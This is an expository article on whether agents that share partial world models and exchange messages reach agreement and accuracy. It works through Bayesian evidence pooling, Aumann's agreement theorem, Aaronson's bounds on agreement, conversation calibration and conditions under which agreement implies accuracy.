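# Do Agents That Share Partial World Models Converge on the Truth?

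## What does it mean for agents to align their world models?

Agents that each see part of a world and exchange messages about it may still end up with different beliefs, or agree on false ones. Economists, statisticians, control engineers and AI researchers have studied this problem, mostly in separate literatures with their own vocabularies. An agent here can be a person, a robot, a sensor running software or a program built on a language model. It needs a source of evidence, a stored description of its surroundings that the evidence can change, and a way to communicate with the other agents.

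*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) starts two simulated robots in different rooms of a house and lets them talk while they do household chores. Each robot keeps a map that the other cannot read. The map is a tree in which the house branches into rooms, rooms into furniture, and furniture into the objects on or in it. It leaves out rooms the robot has not visited and the contents of cupboards it has not opened. If one robot needs an apple that only the other has seen, it must either search the house or get the location in a message.

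Such a map is a simple world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world, and finds no consensus today on what a world model should predict or how to build one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In other words, a world model is an agent's internal description of what exists, how it is arranged and how it changes, which the agent uses to predict what it has not seen. The robots' trees describe what exists and how it is arranged. A fuller model would also describe change, for example that apples stay where someone puts them and that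 used cups tend to end up in the sink. Aligning two world models means bringing them into agreement, either about the facts of the moment (where the apple is) or about the structure itself (what counts as a room, how often cups move).

The usual formal setting has a hidden state of the world, a rule for how the state changes, and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. An agent that cannot see the state has a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states. Its *prior* is its belief before taking in a piece of evidence, and its *posterior* is its belief afterwards. A *private observation*, which economists call a signal, is evidence that one agent has and the others lack. Two robots in one house have different beliefs because they have different private observations, and *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to that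 difference.

### How evidence combines

Suppose three sensors watch one machine. Each reports a fault with probability 0.7 if there is one and 0.3 if there is none. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 1. All three sensors report a fault.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a reading should make. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

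The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there is none. For one alarm it is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A sensor on its own therefore reaches odds of 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. If the sensors err independently, so that for a machine in a given condition one sensor's mistake makes another's no more likely, then the ratios multiply:

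1 × (7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of about 93%. This is the *pooled belief*, which a correct reasoner would hold given all the private observations.

Averaging beliefs gives a different result from pooling evidence. If three sensors each put the probability of a fault at 70%, the average is 70%, the same as for one sensor alone. If two sensors report a fault and the third reports none, their beliefs are 70%, 70% and 30%, which average about 57%. Pooling the evidence gives 70%, because the all-clear cancels one of the alarms. The difference matters because much of the theory of opinion formation relies on averaging, especially the DeGroot rule, under which each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs.

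Multiplication, though, requires the sensors to provide separate evidence. If all three take their reading from one thermometer, three alarms are no more evidence than one, and 70% is the right answer after all. Multiplying in that case would be double counting, because it treats one piece of evidence as several.

The prior also matters. If only one machine in a hundred has a fault, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same three independent alarms raise the probability of a fault to only about 11%. One alarm alone would raise it to 2.3%. That figure is low enough to look reassuring, so a receiver needs to know that the sensor started from 1% to recognize it as the result of an alarm.

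### What a message can carry

An agent can send its raw observations. For example, a robot might report that it saw a red cup on the kitchen counter, and the receiver would work out the consequences with its own model. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) proved in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that no other language lets a team do better than sending observations, if the agents' observations together determine the state of the world and every message has the same communication cost. The result doesn't hold when these costs differ. Two robots trying to meet on a grid may do better to send one coordinate, or a distance from a known landmark, if that has a lower communication cost than a full position.

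Sending probabilities is far more compact than sending all the evidence behind them. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes an expert on economic history and an expert on monetary policy who want to forecast unemployment. They would need years to tell each other everything they have learned, but only a moment to share a forecast. In the sensor example, the compression loses no information the receiver needs, because a receiver who knows the prior can recover the ratio of 7/3 from the announced 70%, and one who also knows that the sensors are independent can get to 93%.

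Sharing decisions usually conveys less information than sharing beliefs. Suppose each of three sensors controls a switch and turns the machine off only when its own probability of a fault exceeds 90%. An alarm raises that probability to 70% and an all-clear lowers it to 30%, so the sensor leaves the machine running either way. Anyone who sees only the switches learns nothing about the fault, even when all three sensors raise an alarm and their pooled belief of 93% would justify turning the machine off. Decisions do have a practical advantage, because agents can convey them without sending a message. Goldman and Zilberstein call it indirect communication when one robot's action changes what another observes.

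Finally, an agent can send part of the model itself. It might send a whole branch of its map, a rule (the humans here put clean cups in the left-hand cupboard), or the fact that its camera confuses apples with tomatoes. Such a message changes how the receiver interprets later observations.

How much a receiver can learn from a message depends on what the agents know about one another. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the robots' radio sometimes drops messages. The first robot sends the location of the cup and the second receives it. Both now know where the cup is, but the first does not know that the second knows. The second robot could send an acknowledgement, but that might also get lost, so the second would not know whether the first had received it. No number of acknowledgements can make the cup's location common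 knowledge. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) avoids this problem by assuming that messages arrive instantly and intact, and that all the agents have common knowledge of this and of their shared model of the world. Many of the clean results about communicating agents need similar assumptions, which real systems often break.

### Agreement, accuracy and truth learning

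Frongillo and colleagues give definitions that keep agreement apart from accuracy. Let *a* and *b* be two agents' estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a fault. Let *μ* be the estimate that follows from both agents' observations together, and let E stand for the average over all the ways the evidence could have turned out. Then for a chosen tolerance *ε*:

- the agents agree within *ε* if ¼ E[(*a* − *b*)²] ≤ *ε*;
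- the first agent is accurate within *ε* if E[(*μ* − *a*)²] ≤ *ε*, and likewise for the second with *b*.

The factor of ¼ turns the squared gap between the agents into the squared distance of each from their midpoint. Accuracy is measured against the pooled belief rather than the truth, which is fair because no method of exchanging evidence can extract more information than the evidence contains.

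Squared distance is sometimes a bad measure of how much agents disagree. If one agent puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in ten billion, the squared difference is tiny, but the odds they would offer differ by a factor of about a hundred million. For such cases, Frongillo and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which responds strongly to such differences between small probabilities.

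With the definitions above, two agents who are each accurate within *ε* also agree within *ε*, because beliefs that are both close to the pooled belief must be close to each other. But agents can agree perfectly and still be far from the pooled belief. Suppose each robot has a switch in its own room, and a lamp in the hall lights when exactly one of the two switches is up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Each robot sees only its own switch, so it puts the chance that the lamp is on at 50%. The robots agree from the start, and however many times they told each other "50%", nothing would change. If they told each other the positions of their switches, both would know whether the lamp was on. Frongillo and colleagues present the same case with two random bits. The agents' disagreement is zero, but their squared error is ¼, the same as for someone who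 has seen neither bit.

Checking the robots' track record would not expose the problem either. An agent has good *calibration* if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. The lamp is on half the time, so always answering "50%" is perfectly calibrated. An agent can therefore be well calibrated while ignoring most of the available evidence.

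Accurate agents can still be wrong. Three sensors that share everything reach 93% confidence that the machine is faulty, the best their evidence allows, but in about one such case out of fourteen the machine is fine. They need more evidence to get closer to certainty. *Truth learning* means that beliefs approach certainty in the true state as the number of observations or agents grows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) calls a version in which agents act one after another asymptotic learning. In this version, the belief an onlooker could form from the first *n* actions tends to 1 if the statement in question is true and to 0 if it is false.

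Adding agents does not guarantee this, even when everyone reasons well. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives an example in which each member of a large population has a private observation that is right with probability 2/3. The first hundred members form a "Senate", which combines its members' observations optimally and announces a decision. Everyone else sees only that decision and their own observation. A single observation, worth odds of 2 to 1, cannot outweigh the Senate's decision, so everyone follows it. The majority of a hundred such observations is wrong about three times in 10,000, so on average the followers' beliefs are very close to the pooled belief and count as accurate by any ordinary tolerance. But a population of a million errs as often as a population of two hundred, because the observations of everyone outside the Senate never reach anyone else. If all million observations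 were pooled, an error would be practically impossible.

### Why sharing matters for planning

Agents mostly want beliefs so they can act on them, and whether a team's members share their observations affects how hard it is to find a good plan. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) analysed teams whose members have a common reward but see different things, in a model with no separate channel for messages. With two or more agents, and fewer time steps than the world has states, deciding whether some joint plan earns at least a given expected reward is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it could guess the right answer and only had to check it. It has been proven that no algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Because real computers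 cannot guess this way, complexity theorists expect the worst cases to take longer than exponential time.

The number of possible plans gives some sense of the difficulty. A plan must specify each agent's action after every sequence of observations it might have made. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 sequences over ten steps. If there are also two possible actions, a single agent has 2 to the power 1,024 possible plans, a number with 309 digits.

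The proof shows why it matters that the agents can't communicate. It uses a game in which the environment picks two squares on an enormous board and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team incurs a penalty if the two tiles break the rules about which tiles may sit side by side. Since neither agent knows the other's square, the only safe plan is for both to work from the same complete, consistent tiling of the board. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

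Pynadath and Tambe showed that when communication is free, a team loses nothing by sharing every observation. A team that shares everything can work out from the full record which messages a team that shares less would have sent, and then act exactly as that team would have acted, so it performs at least as well. Agents that share everything also have the same information at every step, so a single planner that sees all the observations can replace them. The complexity of the planning problem then drops to PSPACE-complete, where PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. This is still hard, but no harder than planning for one agent that sees only part of the state. If the combined observations always reveal the state, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.

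These reductions require communication to be complete and to carry no penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein found that when messages are penalized, the worst case is as hard as it is without communication. The penalty may be so high that the best plan is to stay silent, so a planner that must allow for silence still has to solve the original problem.

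## Must rational agents who exchange opinions come to agree?

Agents that share a prior and all their observations reach the same belief if they reason correctly. In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge between them, even if neither knows what the other has observed.

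### Information partitions and Aumann's proof

Aumann's model has a finite set of states, exactly one of which is true. Each agent has an *information partition*, which divides the states into non-overlapping cells. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state.

In one example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Agent A learns which of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Agent B learns which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Both agents know both partitions, and each calculates the probability that the true state is 3 or 4. A's answer is 1/3 if the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and 0 if it is in {7,8,9}. B's answer is 1/2 if the state is in {1,2,3,4}, and 0 otherwise.

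Suppose the true state is 1, so that A's belief is 1/3 and B's is 1/2. Each can work out the other's number before anyone speaks. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and B's belief is 1/2 in all three. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and A's belief is 1/3 in all four. They still disagree, which is consistent with Aumann's theorem because the numbers are not common knowledge. B does not know that A knows B's number. As far as B can tell, the state might be 4, in which case A would know only that it was 4, 5 or 6 and could not tell whether B's belief was 1/2 or 0.

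We can find what is common knowledge by starting from the true state, adding every state that shares a cell with it in either partition, and repeating this for each new state until there are no more to add. The resulting set, C, is the smallest set of states that the agents commonly know to contain the true one. Here, starting from state 1, A's partition adds 2 and 3, and B's adds 4. State 4 then leads to 5 and 6, and the process continues until it reaches 9. So at the start the agents have common knowledge only that the state is one of the nine.

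To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability is *a* and B's is *b*. Then A's probability must be *a* in every one of A's cells inside C, including those that A knows to be false. These cells divide up C completely, so the probability of the event given C is a weighted average of A's probabilities across them, which is *a*. B's cells also divide up C completely, so the same probability is *b*. Therefore *a* = *b*. The same reasoning applies to a school where 40% of every class plays an instrument. The figure for the whole school is then 40%, so if every pupil takes one bus and the share of players is the same on every bus, that share must also be 40%.

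### How announcements produce agreement

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how agents can reach common knowledge by talking. One agent announces its posterior, the other updates and announces its own, and they continue in turn. If they have a common prior and finite partitions, they reach the same posterior after finitely many steps. In the nine-state example, with state 1 true, the conversation goes as follows.

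| Announcement | States it rules out | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where A would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where B would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 again | 4, where A would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Each agent could predict the other's first announcement, so neither learns anything about the state from it. But these two announcements change what the agents know about each other. Once B has publicly said 1/2, if A's cell were {4,5,6}, A could rule out 5 and 6 and would be certain of state 4. Instead, A repeats 1/3, which is the only announcement that changes either agent's probability. B can now rule out state 4 and lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

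The process has to end because there are finitely many states to rule out. Once a full round of announcements rules out nothing, each agent's own number would have been the same in every state that remains publicly possible. The numbers are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

A conversation can look stuck for much longer than this one. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that for any number *n* there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and then agree. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely states, divided in order into cells of four for A and cells of five for B, whose last cell is {16}. The event is {1,6,11} and the true state is 2. A says 1/4 and B says 1/5, each repeats the same number, and then A says 1/4 again and B changes to 1/4. Each repetition rules out between one and three states, although an observer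 who tracked only the numbers would see a deadlock.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, therefore count a dialogue as over only when neither agent will change its mind again. In both examples here, the agreed number is also the pooled belief, but this is not always the case.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that rational agents can reach agreement in a fairly short conversation. He had started from the conjecture that honest, rational people might disagree because such a conversation, though finite, could be absurdly long.

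Two agents approximately agree if the probability that their estimates differ by more than *ε* is at most *δ*. (Here *ε* limits the difference itself, not its average square.) Aaronson proved that agents who take turns announcing their estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1 reach this agreement within 1/(*δε*²) messages. With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, however much each agent knows. But the probability is calculated from the agents' common prior, so the guarantee no longer holds if that prior fits the world badly.

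The proof tracks expected squared error, meaning the squared distance between an agent's estimate and the true value, averaged over all states. After A announces an estimate, B has that estimate as well as its own evidence. B's error is then lower than A's by exactly the average squared gap between their estimates. If the gap exceeds *ε* with probability at least *δ*, its average square is at least *δε*². So until the agents agree, each speaker's error is at least *δε*² below the previous speaker's. The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so it can fall by this amount at most 1/(*δε*²) times.

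In the nine-state example, A's error is 4/27 at its first announcement. B's error is 3/27 after hearing A, and A's error falls to 2/27 after hearing B and stays there.

Rational agents would therefore argue very differently from people. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that it is 90%. Bob's next estimate should average 90% across all the cases in which Alice would announce 90%, whereas a person might move only to 10% or 15%. Aaronson says Alice herself should expect this average, which is too strong, because in the nine-state example A announces 1/3 while knowing that B will answer 1/2. An onlooker who has heard only A's number should expect B's answer to average 1/3, and the proof of the bound needs no more than that.

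Exact estimates might take unlimited bits to write down, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. It uses an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who has the same prior as Alice and Bob. Charlie hears every message but has no private observations, so Alice and Bob can both calculate his current estimate. On each turn the speaker sends "high" if its estimate is more than *ε*/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than *ε*/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

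If Alice and Bob are more than *ε* apart, at least one of them is more than *ε*/2 from Charlie. When that agent speaks, its message of "high" or "low" moves Charlie's estimate by more than *ε*/4. A Bayesian's estimate moves only in response to new information, so Charlie's expected error falls. If the other agent speaks first and closes much of the gap to Charlie, that message has also moved an estimate and lowered someone's error. The three agents' expected errors can only fall and cannot go below zero, so large disagreements must eventually end. The number of bits is still on the order of 1/(*δε*²), but the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. When *δ* and *ε* are both 0.1, the bound is about three million messages.

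Some questions need long conversations under this procedure. Aaronson builds one from a chain of small terms, each of which depends on one bit of Alice's evidence and one of Bob's. Every announcement settles one term and lets the listener evaluate another that the speaker cannot, so a new disagreement replaces the old one. This goes on for almost 1/*ε*² messages. Two messages are enough if each agent instead sends a short list of its bits, with more random noise added to each successive bit. The agents agree sooner that way but learn less about the quantity. For protocols in general, the best lower limit Aaronson could prove is on the order of log(1/*ε*) bits, which is far below the known upper limit.

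With *N* agents on a network, the number of messages is on the order of *Ng*²/(*δε*²), where *g* is the greatest distance between any two agents, counted in links. If everyone talks through one central agent, *g* is 2 and the number of messages grows in proportion to *N*.

### What the computation costs

Even a short conversation can require enormous calculations. If each agent's evidence is a string of *n* bits, the prior covers up to 2²ⁿ states, far too many to list. Aaronson therefore assumes only that the agents can compute the quantity in any given state and draw random states that fit what either agent might have observed.

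Before the conversation, each agent builds a tree of samples. It draws states that fit its own evidence, then for each one draws states that the other agent would consider possible, and so on, with one level per message. As messages arrive, the agent gives less weight to branches in which those messages would have been unlikely. Estimates from samples are slightly off, and a small error can change the message when an estimate lies at the boundary between two messages. The agents therefore add random noise to what they send, so that a small error only slightly changes the probability of each message.

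The imitation is so close that a referee who saw all the evidence and the whole transcript could barely tell these agents from perfect Bayesians. The computation required does not depend on *n*, but it is exponential in 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). Even with *ε* and *δ* both at 1/2, a tolerance so loose that agreement means little, Aaronson counts more than 2 to the power 36,864 uses of the two abilities, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, which is a fair reading of how the computation grows with the amount of evidence, but nobody could run the procedure. He expects agreement to take less computation in practice, because people who have had conversations before can presumably sample states that fit what the other person has just said.

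### Agreement without a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with a condition that one can check against a record of past predictions. In the paper's example, a predictive model has learned from far more patients than a doctor has, but the doctor can see things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two take turns predicting the outcome of a new case until their predictions are within *ε* of each other, and then they learn the actual outcome.

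The condition is *conversation calibration*. On the days when the doctor predicted 30% and the model then predicted 60% in a particular round, the outcome should occur 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of predictions and every round, and the doctor's responses to the model must meet the same standard. Bayesian reasoning requires much more, because a Bayesian's prediction has to be right on average given everything said so far, not just the last two predictions. Conversation calibration still prevents an agent from ignoring an informative partner, since the agent's errors would then show a pattern when sorted by the partner's last prediction.

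Falling error again forces agreement. If the outcome occurs on 60% of the days in question, a prediction of 60% has an average squared error of 0.24, and a prediction of 30% has 0.33. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the predictions. So every answer that differs from the previous one by more than *ε* lowers the average squared error by more than *ε*².

If both parties are conversation-calibrated over enough days, they agree within 1/(*δε*²) rounds on all but a fraction *δ* of the days, the same bound as Aaronson's. Over those days, their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. Bayesians with a correct common prior are automatically conversation-calibrated, so Aaronson's theorem is a special case of Collina and colleagues' result. But the final predictions need not reach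 the pooled belief. For example, the two robots that always say "50%" about the hall lamp are conversation-calibrated, and they agree at once.

This version is practical on the machine's side, because an efficient algorithm can make any predictive model's answers approximately conversation-calibrated against any partner, with no assumptions about how the cases arise. The algorithm cannot calibrate the doctor, so the doctor's calibration remains an assumption. The method also needs a long run of cases with known outcomes, and it offers no guarantee for any particular day.

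The doctor and the model can also each name the treatment that looks best, instead of exchanging numerical predictions, and stop when each estimates that the other's choice is within *ε* of its own in expected benefit. This takes at most 1/(*δε*) rounds, however many outcomes are possible. When *δ* and *ε* are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 for numerical predictions. With *n* parties, it is enough for one party to be calibrated with each of the others and for each of them to be calibrated with it. The limit for numerical predictions then becomes 2*n*/(*δε*²) rounds.

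### Many agents and many questions

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies *N* agents that must agree on *M* questions. The agents are people and AI systems, and each question is how well an outcome serves some human objective. Every pair of agents must agree within *ε* on every question, except with probability *δ*. Their priors may differ by a distance *ν*, which is at most 1 in the bounds below, and each question has at least *D* possible states. Nayebi gives three lower bounds on how many bits the agents must exchange in the worst case, even if they are honest and have unlimited computing power.

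| Bits needed, up to a constant factor | Protocols covered |
|---|---|
| *MN*² log(1/*ε*) | All |
| *MN*² (*ν* + log(1/*ε*)) | Those that end with the agents' posteriors less than about half as far apart as their priors were |
| *MN*² (*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)) | Those in which each bit shifts likelihoods by at most a fixed factor and the agents first build a common prior by one particular method |

The second bound adds little to the first, because *ν* is at most 1. The third is far larger when there are many states, but it assumes that the agents' partitions link all the states in a single chain with no spare connections. It applies to only one way of overcoming different priors, and another way might be more efficient.

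The factor of *N*² is doubtful. The proof of the first bound in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) assumes a uniform common prior and adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents, as if each pair had to settle its differences separately. But one message can serve many pairs. With a common prior and a central agent to relay messages, Aaronson's protocol needs a number of bits proportional to *N* for fixed *ε* and *δ*, which is less than the supposed minimum once the group is large enough. The factor of *M* is easier to accept, since unrelated questions need separate answers.

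Nayebi also shows that agents with different priors can agree. They first exchange messages until they can construct a common prior, then follow Aaronson's protocol. This takes on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages in total. Nayebi concludes that people should choose a small set of objectives for AI systems, because trying to encode all human values would be intractable. The bounds support this only if the number of objectives, *M*, is enormous, since doubling *M* only doubles the lower bound.

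Limited computing power is a more serious obstacle. When agents must estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's procedure takes time exponential in *D*. Some of that time is unavoidable for any method of this kind. If two agents' priors differ only over a state with a probability of about one in a billion, they need on the order of a billion samples to find the difference.

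## When agents agree, are they right?

Two agents can agree from the start and still learn nothing useful, as the robots with the hall lamp did. In the version where each agent sees one of two independent random bits and they estimate whether the bits differ, both give a probability of 1/2 and stop, although together they know the answer. This case meets every condition of Aumann's theorem, since the agents share a prior, reason perfectly and have common knowledge of each other's beliefs.

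Adding more agents does not necessarily make their shared belief more accurate. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) describes *n* agents who each hold a random bit and want to know whether the sum of all the bits is odd. Even someone who knew every bit except one would put the probability at 1/2. The agents therefore agree on 1/2 immediately, and a guess based on that belief is right half the time, however large the group.

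### Substitutes and complements

The value of an observation can be measured by how much it lowers expected squared error, and may depend on what is already known. Two observations are *substitutes* if each is worth less once the other is known, and *complements* if each is worth more. The table gives the value of two observations learned one after the other.

| Evidence and question | Value of the first | Value of the second |
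|---|---|---|
| Two independent random bits: do they differ? | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two copies of one random bit: is it 1? | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two independent sensors, each right 70% of the time: is there a fault? (prior 50%) | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| The same two sensors (prior 1%) | 0.000074 | 0.000125 |

The random bits are extreme complements, and the copies are extreme substitutes. The sensors are substitutes when there is a 50% chance of a fault, because the second reading often repeats what the first already showed.

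In the last row, where faults are rare, the second reading is worth more than the first. One alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 2.3%, and a second raises it to 5.2%, but squared error gives little weight to small movements near zero. Whether two observations are substitutes therefore depends on the question, the prior and the measure of error, as well as on the observations.

### A condition under which agreement implies accuracy

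Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement implies accuracy if the agents' observations remain substitutes throughout any conversation. Suppose the messages so far have narrowed A's possible observations to a set *S* and B's to a set *T*. Let *Y* be the true value, *a* and *b* the agents' current beliefs, *μ* the pooled belief, and *c* the belief of an onlooker who knows only *S* and *T*. The evidence satisfies *rectangle substitutes* if, for every choice of *S* and *T*,

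E[(*Y* − *b*)²] − E[(*Y* − *μ*)²] ≤ E[(*Y* − *c*)²] − E[(*Y* − *a*)²],

where E averages over the cases that *S* and *T* leave open. The left side is the value of A's observation to someone who already has B's. The right side is its value to someone who has neither. The name comes from a table with A's possible observations as rows and B's as columns, in which a choice of rows and columns picks out a rectangle.

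The condition has to hold on every rectangle because a conversation can turn substitutes into complements. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which both agents see the same coin flip and each also sees a private bit. The bits match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and differ 90% of the time if it lands tails. The question is again whether the bits differ. At first the agents' observations are substitutes, because learning one agent's observation lowers the expected error from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16, and learning the other's lowers it by only another 0.09. Most of the first gain comes from the coin, which both agents have already seen. Once the coin is public, neither bit improves the prediction without the other. The agents agree immediately on 10% or 90%, although their bits together would give the answer.

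An equivalent form of the condition shows how much it demands:

E[(*μ* − *b*)²] ≤ E[(*a* − *c*)²].

Under rectangle substitutes, B is on average no further from the pooled belief than the onlooker is from A's belief. If A announces its exact belief, the onlooker adopts it. The onlooker's distance from A's belief is then zero, so B must hold the pooled belief. One exact announcement from each agent is therefore enough for both to reach the pooled belief. The nine-state conversation in the previous section violates this condition, because B still said 1/2 after A's first announcement although the pooled belief was 1/3.

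The main theorem covers every protocol, including those with vague or rounded messages. If the evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes and the agents end up agreeing within *ε*, then each is accurate within 10*ε*^(1/3).

The proof divides the range of beliefs, from 0 to 1, into *N* intervals, each no longer than 2/*N*. Let *g* be the average squared gap between the agents' final beliefs, which is at most 4*ε*. A boundary placed at random is unlikely to fall between two beliefs that are close together, so some placement of the boundaries puts the agents' final beliefs in different intervals with probability at most *N*√*g*.

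Now imagine that someone tells B which interval contains A's belief. B's expected squared distance from the pooled belief is the sum of two parts:

- **What B learns from the interval.** B can nearly always guess the interval, because it is nearly always the one that contains B's own belief. This part is at most 2*N*√*g*.
- **What B would still lack.** Take *S* to be the observations that put A's belief in that interval. By rectangle substitutes, this part is at most the squared distance between A's belief and that of an onlooker who knows only the interval. Both beliefs lie in the interval, so it is at most 4/*N*².

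Widening the intervals shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. If we set *N* to *g*^(−1/6) and ignore rounding it to a whole number, the total is 6*g*^(1/3). Since *g* is at most 4*ε*, this is less than 10*ε*^(1/3).

The cube root makes the guarantee weak. In the table below, a typical distance is the square root of the average squared distance.

| *ε* | Typical gap between the agents | Guaranteed squared error | Typical distance from the pooled belief, at most |
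|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.3 percentage points | 1 | 100 points (no guarantee) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 points | 0.1 | 32 points |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.006 points | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0002 points | 0.001 | 3.2 points |

On a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, an agent that ignores all evidence and says 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only if *ε* is below about 0.000016, which means the agents are typically within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

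Rational agents can do much better than this by choosing a good protocol. Frongillo and colleagues show that if rectangle substitutes holds and both agents announce their first beliefs, rounded to the nearest percentage point, each typically ends up within one point of the pooled belief. The general bound is looser because it also covers conversations in which the agents agree after revealing very little.

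The theorem also implies that agreement lasts under rectangle substitutes. Agents who agree are already near the pooled belief, and further messages cannot raise their expected error, so they stay near that belief and each other. Without this condition, agents can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply, as they would if one robot mentioned its switch.

If the condition fails by a small amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. Suppose the inequality holds on average for every division of the cases into rectangles once *d* is added to its right side. Agents who agree within *ε* are then accurate within 10*ε*^(1/3) + *d*. For the two random bits *d* is 0.25, and for the coin example it is 0.09. The agents agree exactly in both examples, so *ε* is zero and the bound is *d*, which equals their error. Frongillo and colleagues prove similar results for the Kullback–Leibler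 divergence and most other common measures of error, provided the evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes under the same measure.

### Observations that are independent given the outcome

The condition is hard to check because even a modest set of possible observations has an enormous number of rectangles. A simpler condition is that the observations are independent once the outcome is fixed, as with sensors that err independently. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give a short proof that under this condition agreement implies accuracy for any number of agents.

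They measure the value of evidence in bits. The mutual information I(*X*; *W*) is the average amount by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about the outcome *W*, and a yes-or-no question with even odds starts with one bit of uncertainty. I(*Y*; *W* | *X*) is the further reduction from learning *Y* when *X* is already known. For any three variables,

I(*Y*; *W*) − I(*Y*; *W* | *X*) = I(*X*; *Y*) − I(*X*; *Y* | *W*).

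If *X* and *Y* are independent given the outcome, the last term is zero and the right side is I(*X*; *Y*). This cannot be negative, so *Y* is worth no more to someone who knows *X* than to someone who does not. All the observations together are therefore worth at most the sum of their separate values.

Conversation preserves this independence because each message depends only on the speaker's own observation and the messages before it. If no agent's private observation would add more than *e* bits of information about the outcome, given everything said so far, then the unshared evidence of all *n* agents would add at most *ne* bits in total. With ten agents and a limit of 0.001 bits each, the group loses at most 0.01 bits. This bound does not apply to the two random bits, which provide one bit of information together even though each provides none alone, because they are independent of each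 other but not given the outcome.

Measuring in bits instead of squared error also changes the sensors with rare faults from complements to substitutes, because the second reading is worth slightly less (0.00479 bits) than the first (0.00483 bits). Independence given the outcome therefore does not guarantee rectangle substitutes for squared error, and neither theorem simply contains the other.

Mossel and colleagues prove an exact result for agents who have reached common knowledge of their beliefs. It holds under these conditions:

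- The state of the world has two possible values, each with a prior probability of 1/2.
- Given the state, the agents' observations are independent draws from one distribution, which differs between the two states.
- The agents are Bayesians who know this set-up.
- They communicate in any way that ends with common knowledge of everyone's exact belief.

The agents' shared belief is then exactly the pooled belief, for a group of any size. The chance that they favour the wrong state falls exponentially as the group grows, so agents that agree achieve truth learning as well as accuracy. The proof extends easily to agents whose observations come from different distributions, such as sensors of different quality.

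The proof uses *Z*, the sum of the logarithms of all the agents' likelihood ratios. Because the observations are independent, the pooled belief depends only on *Z* and increases with it. Among the cases in which the agents share a particular belief, no agent's own evidence can be correlated with the pooled belief, because the agent could otherwise use that evidence to improve its estimate. Since *Z* is the sum of the agents' evidence, it is also uncorrelated with the pooled belief in those cases. But a quantity that varies is always correlated with an increasing function of itself, so *Z* cannot vary within those cases. The shared belief therefore already reflects all the evidence.

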